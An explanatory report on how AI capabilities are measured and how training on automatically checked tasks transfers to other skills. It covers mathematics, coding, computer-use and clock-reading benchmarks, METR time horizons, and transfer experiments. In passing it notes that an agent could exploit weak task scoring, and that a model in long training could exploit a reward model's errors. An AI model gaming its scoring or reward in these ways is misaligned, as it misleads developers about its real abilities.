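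Epoch corrected errors in the problems in June 2026, so the last two scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. A model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a case from January 2026 in which a fault in the grader had denied some models credit for a problem they had solved. Some, possibly much, of the jump from 38% to 97.6% may therefore come from corrections to the test. The rise from about 6% to 38% was on the original set.

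OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withholds. If it had simply learned the solutions, it should have done better on the 28, but with so few problems the difference isn't statistically significant.

Some problems remain hard for models even when a program can check the answers perfectly. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 unsolved conjectures from a well-known list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, the proof assistant. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). The low score is unsurprising, because Bloom picked the problems for their interest and difficulty, and mathematicians had already failed to solve them. But the same model had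 solved nearly all of Tier 4, and ease of checking doesn't explain the large gap between the two results.

### Coding

Coding scores also depend heavily on task difficulty. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares several models on Terminal-Bench, where an agent works from a command line and automated tests check the result. On version 2.1, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% and Kimi K3, an openly available model, scored 88.3%. On the harder version 4, Astra scored 57.9% and K3 scored 21.5%. Version 2.1 had become too easy to reveal the large difference in ability between the two models.

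No model in Cognition's comparison exceeded 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1, another set of programming tasks. Cognition sells a coding model and maintains the FrontierCode leaderboard, so these figures need independent confirmation. They are also slightly dated because OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 by November 2026, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*.

### Task length as a yardstick

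Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 50% on one may be harder to reach than 90% on another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, proposes measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep working, and models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

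METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If h is the model's horizon and t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t))),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Its average on METR's software tasks was about 0.6, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a horizon of two hours would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need tasks of about 24 minutes.

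The curve is an average over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, reached about 4.9 hours, according to Metvert's *METR Benchmarking*. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, guessed in January that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

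The interval was so wide because METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to estimate how long people would take. Once a model solves nearly everything in the suite, the estimate depends on a handful of results and on choices in the analysis. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models (METR, 2026). From May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, which could still show that a model was very capable at software but not how capable.

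METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes much longer tasks, some new open-ended ones on which models did less well, and continued exponential growth in some abilities. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about one working week and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that growth continued beyond the range of the old task suite.

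### The same yardstick in other fields

All of this concerns software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea more widely, using published scores from nine benchmarks. Where METR had results for individual tasks or groups of tasks, it estimated the horizon and the slope β together. For benchmarks that report only an overall score, it assumed β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

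In that study, mathematics contests, science questions and software all had horizons of between 50 and 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld, where an agent works from pictures of the screen, and WebArena, where it can read the text and structure of web pages. They were growing at a similar rate, so computer use was about two years behind the other skills but not falling further behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months, but that software is not a language model trained with RLVR.

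The computer-use figures are among the least certain because METR had no results by task length for OSWorld and had to assume the slope. But such errors probably can't explain the whole gap. METR (2026) later repeated that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude.

### Computer use

An OSWorld task seems ideal for RLVR. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task as an instruction, a saved copy of a computer's state, and a script that inspects the final state and returns a score. A developer can restore the saved copy and let the model try again any number of times. The tasks take people about two minutes, and in the original study people completed 72% of them. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was scoring 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark.

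*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must claim travel expenses. It has to read the company's guide, find the receipts among emails and bank records, recover an employee's details from an earlier report, and notice a new email that changes the claim. It must also ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting. A script checks most of the outcome, and a language model judges matters such as whether an email is appropriate, which account for about 12% of the total score.

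Full completion requires every check to pass, and there are about 27 per task. The partial score gives credit for each one. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checks would get a partial score of 96% for the task, but the task would still count as a failure. The best results in June 2026 were:

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
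| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 look equal on partial credit, but Opus 4.7 fully completed more tasks. A later score therefore shows progress beyond the 20.6% completion rate only if it also counts fully completed tasks. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra set "a new frontier" in computer use, but many different completion rates would fit that description. Scores also depend on the agents' tools. *OSWorld 2.0* gave its agents screenshots, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a later system, let its agent run commands directly as well as click and type, so the later system's scores aren't comparable with most of the original *OSWorld 2.0* scores.

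If we treat every task as taking the median 1.6 hours, METR's shortcut gives the best result a horizon of roughly 20 minutes. The older Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, some 36 times as long. The comparison is crude because the slope for these tasks is unknown and all-or-nothing marking is severe. But the gap is close to the one METR found in 2025, so the high scores on short tasks don't mean computer use has caught up.

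Dwarkesh Patel blames part of the delay on poor grindability, the difficulty of practising a task many times over. Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same purchase, and building a copy of its site takes a lot of work. *OSWorld 2.0* supports both points. It uses custom-built versions of 31 web services, partly to avoid blocks on automated visitors, and a small group of trained annotators made about 90% of its tasks by hand. Tasks proposed by a language model were often shallow, with unrealistic materials and scoring that an agent could exploit.

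Even with a perfect copy, practice on long tasks is expensive. At $72 an attempt, eight attempts at one OSWorld 2.0 task cost almost $580. A developer would pay less to run its own model, but a short mathematics problem costs only a few cents. This difference in cost may help explain why models do well on short tasks that are cheap to repeat and badly on long ones, though long tasks also contain more opportunities for mistakes.

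Patel also mentions that models see much less high-quality visual material than text in pretraining, and that an hour of video takes up a million tokens of a model's context. These limits probably mattered more at first. The original OSWorld study traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Yet METR found that agents were also weak on WebArena, where they could read the page as text. By 2026, agents could usually handle buttons and menus. On OSWorld 2.0 they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They had most trouble with information that they had to recover or keep up to date, and scored better on tasks that demanded visual precision, so better vision alone wouldn't fix these errors.

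Whether some skills lag because of too little training effort is harder to test, since developers rarely publish how much computing power they use to train each skill. Too little effort may explain why computer use started late, but it doesn't explain the failures in 2026 well, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling agents that operate computers and had strong commercial reasons to improve them.

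### Analog clocks

ClockBench tests whether models can read the time from a clock face. The best model in the 2026 AI Index was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to R&D World. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models released that autumn, which may do better.

Poor grindability can't explain this result. A program can draw a clock showing any of 720 times, in endless designs, and the correct answer is known because the program set the time. Each attempt is short and independent of the last, and training doesn't require copying a website or waiting for a later outcome. If easy checking and repetition were enough, clock reading should have been among the first visual skills that models mastered.

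A shortage of labelled clock pictures in pretraining may explain why models were bad at reading clocks to begin with, but probably not why they still are, since a developer could generate millions of these pictures in an afternoon. General weakness with images doesn't fully explain it either. The same Index reports that the best models came within 0.4 percentage points of the best human experts on MMMU, a test built around charts, diagrams and tables. Reading a clock may depend on precise details, such as the angle between two thin hands, that the image-processing part of a model doesn't preserve.

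By elimination, the most likely cause is that few developers have tried to teach models to read clocks, because hardly anyone would pay for the skill. This is an inference from missing evidence, but an inexpensive experiment could test it. If a model trained on generated images of clocks could then read unfamiliar designs, lack of practice would have been the problem. If it still failed after plenty of practice, the cause would more likely be how the model processes images.

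In a similar example from coding, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that are also graded automatically. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has focused on setups unlike WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison, so it may have missed an acceleration.

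### Whether a checker is enough

Being checkable is not enough for a skill to improve quickly. Clock reading meets every condition for easy practice but still lagged, and almost all the Erdős problems remain unsolved, although solutions can be checked perfectly. Results are also uneven within ordinary technical work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models, even though tests can check code.

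Models can improve without training against an automatic checker. METR (2026) estimates that time horizons doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and that trend starts with GPT-2, years before RLVR came into wide use. The early models improved mostly through more pretraining.

The evidence fits the weaker claim that a checker helps when a developer also has suitable tasks, can run many attempts, and starts from a model that sometimes succeeds. The timing supports this. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, calculated that horizons had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from about threefold a year before then. It predicted that growth would return to the slower pace once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November is also about tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't yet appeared.

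Comparing benchmarks can't show how much of the acceleration RLVR caused, partly because the selection Wei acknowledged leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare. METR added in 2025 that researchers may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make measured progress faster than progress in other fields.

Better benchmarks for hard-to-check work would still not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because successive models also differ in their pretraining, size, tools and thinking time. Cognition's SWE-1.7 scored 37.7% on a benchmark called DeepSWE, and its successor, SWE-2, scored 73.0%. Cognition emphasises that it used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale for SWE-2, but its own training added only 4.5 points, because SWE-2 started from Kimi K3, which already scored 68.5%. K3's developers had themselves used a great deal of reinforcement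 learning on coding, so even this comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of pretraining. To do that, a developer would have to train copies of one pretrained model on the same tasks, with and without verifiable rewards, and test both with the same tools and computing budget.

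## How much does training on checkable tasks improve other abilities?

Training a model on checkable problems usually improves its performance on other checkable problems. Performance on open-ended requests improves less, and much of that improvement seems to come from learning to give a complete, usable answer. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Yin and colleagues, who varied the training questions and the source of the reward separately.

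### One model, three kinds of practice

Yin and colleagues started their main runs from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters and no training as an assistant. They drew 5,000 prompts from each of three pools. The mathematics pool contained competition problems, and the web pool contained questions with known answers, mostly in science and engineering, with some in business, economics and history. The chat pool contained open-ended requests, such as a teacher's request for help with a science project.

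The reward came from either a checker or a reward model. The checker for mathematics was a rule, and the checker for web questions was a small language model that compared the final answer with the reference. The reward model worked on all three pools, but the checkers only on mathematics and web prompts. Every run used the PPO algorithm and went through its prompts 15 times.

The team then tested each model on mathematics, science and code, and on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2 (805 requests) and Arena-Hard (500). In both, a language model judges each response against one from a version of GPT-4, so the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. The AlpacaEval 2 score also corrects for length, because judges tend to favour long answers.

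| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

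All five kinds of training improved mathematics and code by similar amounts. The chat-trained model almost matched the mathematics-trained one on MATH500, although only 4.4% of its prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Training with a checker on the mathematics pool, which contained almost no programming, raised the HumanEval score by 24 points. The checker's advantage was clearer on the hardest problems, from three years of the AIME competition, where the model trained on mathematics with a checker averaged 14.3% and the chat-trained model averaged 11.7%.

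Most of the gain in mathematics and code therefore didn't require an exact checker. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already recognise some correct reasoning. Training also lasted only 60 updates, compared with 10,400 steps for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, so it may mostly have brought out ability the model already had. A run with only 1,000 chat prompts and 15 updates reached 76.4% on MATH500. These results don't show that a reward model could replace a checker in a long training run, where the model would have more time to exploit the reward model's errors.

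The open-ended scores varied much more. On AlpacaEval, the chat-trained model was 31.3 points ahead of the model trained on mathematics with a checker. Replacing the checker with the reward model on the same mathematics prompts closed only 4.4 points of that gap, and replacing the mathematics prompts with chat prompts closed the other 26.9. On web prompts, replacing the checker with the reward model raised the score by 12.7 points. Solutions to a competition problem differ little except in whether they are right, whereas two correct answers about economics can differ a lot in how clear and useful they are. Chat prompts can't be scored with an exact checker, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would help without a reward model.

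### The transfer ratio

A simple way to express how far mathematics training carries over is to divide its gain on an open-ended benchmark by the gain from training directly on open-ended requests:

transfer ratio = (score after mathematics training − base score) / (score after chat training − base score).

A ratio of 1 would mean mathematics training was as good as direct training, and 0 would mean it didn't help. The ratio is (29.9 − 4.3)/(61.2 − 4.3) = 25.6/56.9, or 0.45, on AlpacaEval and (64.2 − 26.5)/(79.4 − 26.5) = 37.7/52.9, or 0.71, on Arena-Hard.

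The ratios for AlpacaEval (0.45) and Arena-Hard (0.71) differ mostly because they are calculated from percentages. On AlpacaEval, mathematics training raised the model's win rate from 4.3% to 29.9%, which increased its odds of winning a comparison more than ninefold. Going from there to the chat-trained model's 61.2% is a slightly larger gain in percentage points but increases the odds less than fourfold. Measured by the logarithm of the odds, the ratios are 0.63 for AlpacaEval and 0.68 for Arena-Hard. The two benchmarks also use different requests and different versions of GPT-4 as the opponent, so their ratios needn't agree exactly.

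The ratio also depends on how much chat training the comparison model received. After five passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval ratio was 0.60. It fell to 0.45 after fifteen, because the chat-trained model kept improving while the mathematics-trained model had nearly stopped. Measured against the model trained on only 1,000 chat prompts, which scored 34.8%, the ratio would be 0.84. The 0.45 figure therefore describes one experiment at one point in training, rather than a general rate of transfer from mathematical to conversational skill.

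Transfer from chat to mathematics was stronger than transfer from mathematics to chat. Chat training produced 93% of the improvement on MATH500 that mathematics training did, and 61% of the improvement on AIME.

In a forum discussion, Jacob Pfau proposed another measure of transfer, the number of extra samples a model needs when it trains in a neighbouring field instead of the field itself. He guessed that reaching a given level would take roughly three to ten times as many samples, though the factor would not be constant because of diminishing returns. His example compared training on olympiad problems with judging which of two proofs is clearer. Results from Yin and colleagues suggest that more samples may not be enough. On AlpacaEval, 1,000 chat prompts raised the score more than 5,000 mathematics prompts did. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many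 checkable web prompts as Yin's team used, scored only 30.3%. That model's training differed in other ways too, but if checkable prompts stop helping at around 30% to 35%, adding more of them will not raise the score to 61%.

### How much of the gain is learning to answer?

A pretrained model has learned to continue text, not to respond to a user and then stop. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training with a checker. Part of the gain on open-ended requests may therefore come from the model finishing its answers.

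A rough calculation suggests how much of the gain could come from finishing more responses. If every cut-off response lost its comparison, the base model must have won 35.6% of the rest to score 26.5% overall. If training had changed only the share of cut-off responses, the score would have risen to 34.5%, which accounts for 8 points of the actual 37.7-point gain. But Arena-Hard gives heavy defeats three times the normal weight. If the cut-off responses were all heavy defeats and every other comparison had normal weight, the same calculation gives a rise of about 22 points. Under these assumptions, finishing more responses would explain between a fifth and three-fifths of the gain. The rest could include improvements in other basic habits, such as keeping to the question.

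The timing supports the same conclusion. The mathematics-trained model made 89% of its eventual AlpacaEval gain by the fifth of its fifteen passes and added less than three points after that. We would expect this pattern if the model learned to answer properly and then had little more to learn about conversation from mathematics.

In the most informative test, Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model already trained to respond to users. Mathematics training with a checker raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while chat training raised it to 35.1%. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 26.0% to 27.2% with mathematics training and to 45.9% with chat training. The transfer ratios were 0.17 on AlpacaEval and 0.06 on Arena-Hard. The Llama model also learned less mathematics, gaining 3.2 points on MATH500 instead of 8.2, so it had less to transfer.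 But even per point gained on MATH500, its improvement on AlpacaEval was only about a quarter of the Qwen model's. This result makes it likely that the Qwen model was mostly learning to respond to users, but doesn't prove it, because the two models differ in family as well as in prior training.

The same explanation doesn't work for mathematics. An analysis of the Qwen model's mistakes on MATH500 found that only 1.8% of the base model's responses had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% after mathematics training and to 20.0% after chat training.

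The choice of judge also affects the size of the gap. A reward model and a language model acting as judge may share preferences that people don't, which would inflate the chat-trained model's scores. When the team replaced the original judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model stayed ahead, but its lead over the mathematics-trained model shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. Gemini gave every model lower scores, which accounts for some of the narrowing. The team didn't have Gemini judge the base model, so the transfer ratio can't be calculated from Gemini's scores. Two smaller reward models gave similar results, but all three reward models came from one family and were trained on the same preference data, so human judges would provide a stronger test.

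Training on mathematics can also undo some of a model's gains on open-ended requests. When Yin and colleagues gave the chat-trained model a second round of training, on mathematics with a checker, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%. A second round on the more varied web questions left the score almost unchanged at 60.4%. A single run that mixed chat and mathematics prompts, with the reward model scoring both, reached 54.0% on AlpacaEval and scored no lower on MATH500 than a run on mathematics prompts alone. A developer can therefore improve a model on both mathematics and open-ended requests, but must include open-ended training to improve the latter.

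All of these tests used single responses of a few thousand tokens, and the team left long tasks with many steps to future work. The overall win rates combine writing with advice and explanations, so we can't tell from them how the models' writing changed.

### From one checkable field to another

Several other experiments have found wider transfer, but they measured it on tasks that a program or an answer key can mark. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most had improved in mathematics without similar gains in other areas. Transfer was better in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained to imitate worked solutions. To test whether the training method was responsible, the team trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions.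 Some copies were trained to imitate a larger model's solutions, and another was trained using GRPO with a reward for the correct answer. The table compares the reinforcement learning copy with the imitation copy that learned the most mathematics.

| Benchmark | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
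| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Reinforcement learning improved every skill in the table. Imitation improved competition mathematics almost as much but made every other skill worse. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's output probabilities much less than imitation did. This is plausible because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts and doesn't have to adopt another model's style. The smaller change helps explain why the model kept its other skills, but not why they improved.

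The gains outside reasoning are less impressive than they look, because most of the average improvement comes from one benchmark, CoQA. The team's transferability index divides the average relative improvement in one group of benchmarks by the average relative improvement in mathematics. For the last four benchmarks in the table, the index is 29%, but it falls to about 5% without CoQA. CoQA's score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%, while the other three rose by 1%, 9% and 14%. A 14-billion-parameter model that gets only 10% on simple questions about a conversation is probably answering in the wrong format, so training may have improved its formatting more than its understanding.

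HaluEval bears on factual accuracy, but its scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. Its questions normally take a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of them right. Scores of 35.7% and 2.3% must include many responses that the grader couldn't read as either. The rise to 40.7% is therefore weak evidence that training a model on mathematics makes it more truthful.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and writing database queries in the language SQL. They then tested each copy in the other three fields, which gave twelve pairs. Their aim was to guarantee a minimum accuracy on new questions. For a test in a different field, with m questions and n answers to each, the following holds with probability 1 −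 δ:

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + √(1/n)) × √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

With 4,096 questions, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, the amount subtracted is 1.125 × 0.0212, or about 2.4 percentage points. The guarantee is an ordinary test score minus a small margin. It requires labelled questions from the new field, so it can't be used to predict transfer to a field where nobody has marked any answers.

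In nine of the twelve pairs, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy. Training on mathematics was the most useful and helped in all three other fields, most of all in general knowledge, where the gain was 25.9 points. Training on SQL did the most harm, leaving the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics 4 points below the base model's score. General-knowledge answers counted only if the model put them in a marked box, which the mathematics training also required, so some of the 25.9-point gain may come from learning to use the box. Zhu and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that training on mathematics teaches broadly useful ways of reasoning, but they didn't separate that effect from the effect of the shared format.

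Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested whether training in one field improves performance in others. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable examples in six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one field at a time. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other fields, but improved meaningfully at logic, tables and simulation only after training on them directly.

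Cheng and colleagues suggest that models see so much mathematics, code and science in pretraining that practice in almost any field can improve those skills. Skills that pretraining covered poorly have to be practiced directly. On this account, transfer depends more on how well pretraining covered a task than on how closely the task resembles the training problems. Pretraining data also include a lot of legal and political writing, so legal and policy work might benefit from training in other fields too. But the team needed an automatic reward for each of its six fields, and did not test that prediction in any of them.

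They also found that removing questions that were too easy or probably faulty improved results in the field they trained on but reduced transfer to other fields. A developer who chooses questions to get the highest score in mathematics may therefore see less improvement in other fields.

The details of the reward can matter as much as the questions. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, gave Qwen3-4B false theorems and rewarded it for finding counterexamples, which a program checked. One version of the reward gave partial credit for an example that satisfied only some of the theorem's conditions, and the other gave credit only for contradicting its conclusion. Both versions led to a 50% success rate on new false theorems, but the model trained without partial credit recognised 65% of true theorems as true, compared with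 34% for the other model.

### New ability or more reliable use of old ability?

RLVR might teach a model to solve problems it previously couldn't, or it might make the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 54%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model would solve only six.

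In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts reached the hundreds. On MATH500 and the 2024 AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts, there were few problems that only the trained model could solve, no more than 1% of the total. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026), replying to the paper, note that DeepSeek's researchers had seen an early sign of this when they developed GRPO.

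*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) makes a similar comparison for 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All were trained on competition mathematics, and most had little or no physics in their reinforcement learning, so their physics scores also measure transfer. The paper divides each change in score into finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing means giving an answer before the token limit, and reliability means being right more often once finished. Reach is the number of problems that only the trained model solved in eight attempts, minus the number that only the base model solved.

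On physics, the 20 models gained an average of 4.6 percentage points at the token limit used in their training. Reliability contributed 2.6 points, finishing 1.7 and reach 0.3. Almost all of the gain therefore came on problems that the base model had solved at least once in eight attempts or had sometimes failed to finish. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics test sets.

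Some of the apparent gain in which problems models can solve was luck. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up under further sampling or a close reading. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives another example of how selection can mislead. The researchers picked eight hard problems because one of their methods had solved each at least once in 16 attempts. The method's success rate on these problems was 9.4%, but it fell to 3.6% with 256 attempts.

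After training a model with RLVR, Zhu and colleagues compressed what it had learned into the smallest change they could make to the base model. For mathematics, that change was 7,726 bits, or less than one kilobyte. Across the four fields, the compressed models kept between 84% and 97% of the original models' accuracy. A kilobyte can't hold many new facts or methods, so most of the improvement must come from redirecting what the model had already learned in pretraining.

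One reason to be careful with the claim that RLVR adds nothing new is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Models don't guess at random, but the base model's advantage over hundreds of attempts may include many correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues draw attention to this difference between a correct answer and correct reasoning.

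The result also varies with the task. Cheng and colleagues found that their trained models solved logic-grid puzzles that the base models couldn't solve even with many attempts, and such puzzles are rare in pretraining data. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the mathematics-trained model still did better than the base model after 32 attempts at each problem from three years of AIME, solving 38.9% of the problems compared with 33.3%. On the 2026 exam alone, the base model solved slightly more problems, 11 to 9. Testing 32 attempts is not enough to show what happens with hundreds.

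Reinforcement learning may also have had less to add because all 20 of Yang's models began as reasoning models that had already learned from worked solutions. Other researchers have reported that very long training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's sample included one model from that work, ProRL v2. When it was held to the limit used in training, its entire gain on physics came from finishing answers within that limit.

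### Why a model needs some successes to learn from

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, which helps explain why the training's reach is so small. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a model needs by training very small models (1.3 to 85 million parameters) on a puzzle game in which the right move was sometimes one the model rarely tried. In each run, the model learned the move either everywhere or not at all. It had an even chance of learning the move when about 35 groups of attempts contained a success.

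If that threshold applied to a larger model, we could estimate the cost of learning a rare skill. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will have at least one success in about 0.8% of its groups of eight attempts. To get 35 groups with a success, it would need about 4,400 groups, or 35,000 attempts. Checking them automatically at a tenth of a cent each would cost $35, while expert reviews at $50 each would cost about $1.76 million. Cheap checking therefore helps most with rare skills, though the threshold comes from tiny models in an artificial game and may be very different elsewhere.

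Correct solutions found during training do not always lead to much improvement. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time both before and after training, even though it had produced some correct solutions in between.

Standard reinforcement learning does little to help a model with problems it never solves. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports almost no improvement from GRPO on problems that a model had failed 64 times in a row. Training on rewritten versions that the model could sometimes answer also improved its performance on the original problems. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO left pass@1024 unchanged, but that training with hints written by the model itself raised it. Abstract hints worked best, and revealing the answer hurt performance.

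Results from physics are less consistent. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tests models on problems where a familiar formula no longer applies. Reinforcement learning brought a 9-billion-parameter model up to the level of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much stronger model, on these problems, but rarely taught it to solve any that the base model had never solved. The researchers then had the model write solutions while it was given the right formula, and trained it to produce the same solutions without the formula. This added 33.1 points. Extra information during training does not always help, however. Yang tried five ways of giving an 8-billion-parameter model the physical set-up of hard problems during reinforcement learning, and found no clear benefit over plain training on new problems.

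The distinction between new ability and reliability matters less for long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete it 82% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now do a task it could seldom do before. Greater reliability could therefore let a model handle much longer tasks, provided that the reliability carries over to the kinds of steps those tasks involve.

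### Evidence from larger models

The controlled experiments described here used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so none was at frontier scale. Yue and colleagues later extended their comparison to Mistral's Magistral Medium, which was trained purely with verifiable rewards and which they describe as close to the frontier in reasoning. They found the same pattern, with many problems that only the base model could solve and very few that only the trained model could. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also allows a comparison of a large model before and after reinforcement learning. But each of these two comparisons covers a single recipe, so neither can separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the reward. Yin and colleagues did separate them, but in small models.

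Their own test of model size went only up to Qwen3-8B-Base, which has twice as many parameters as the smaller model. Its transfer ratio was 0.43 on AlpacaEval and 0.59 on Arena-Hard, compared with 0.45 and 0.71 for the smaller model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that transfer from mathematics to open-ended requests grows with model size.

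## Can training rewards be built where no exact check exists?

Developers can already use reinforcement learning on tasks that no exact rule can grade, such as medical advice and legal questions. They base the reward on an expert's reference answer, a language model's judgement, or both. How well such a reward works depends heavily on why the task was hard to check.

### Why some work is hard to check

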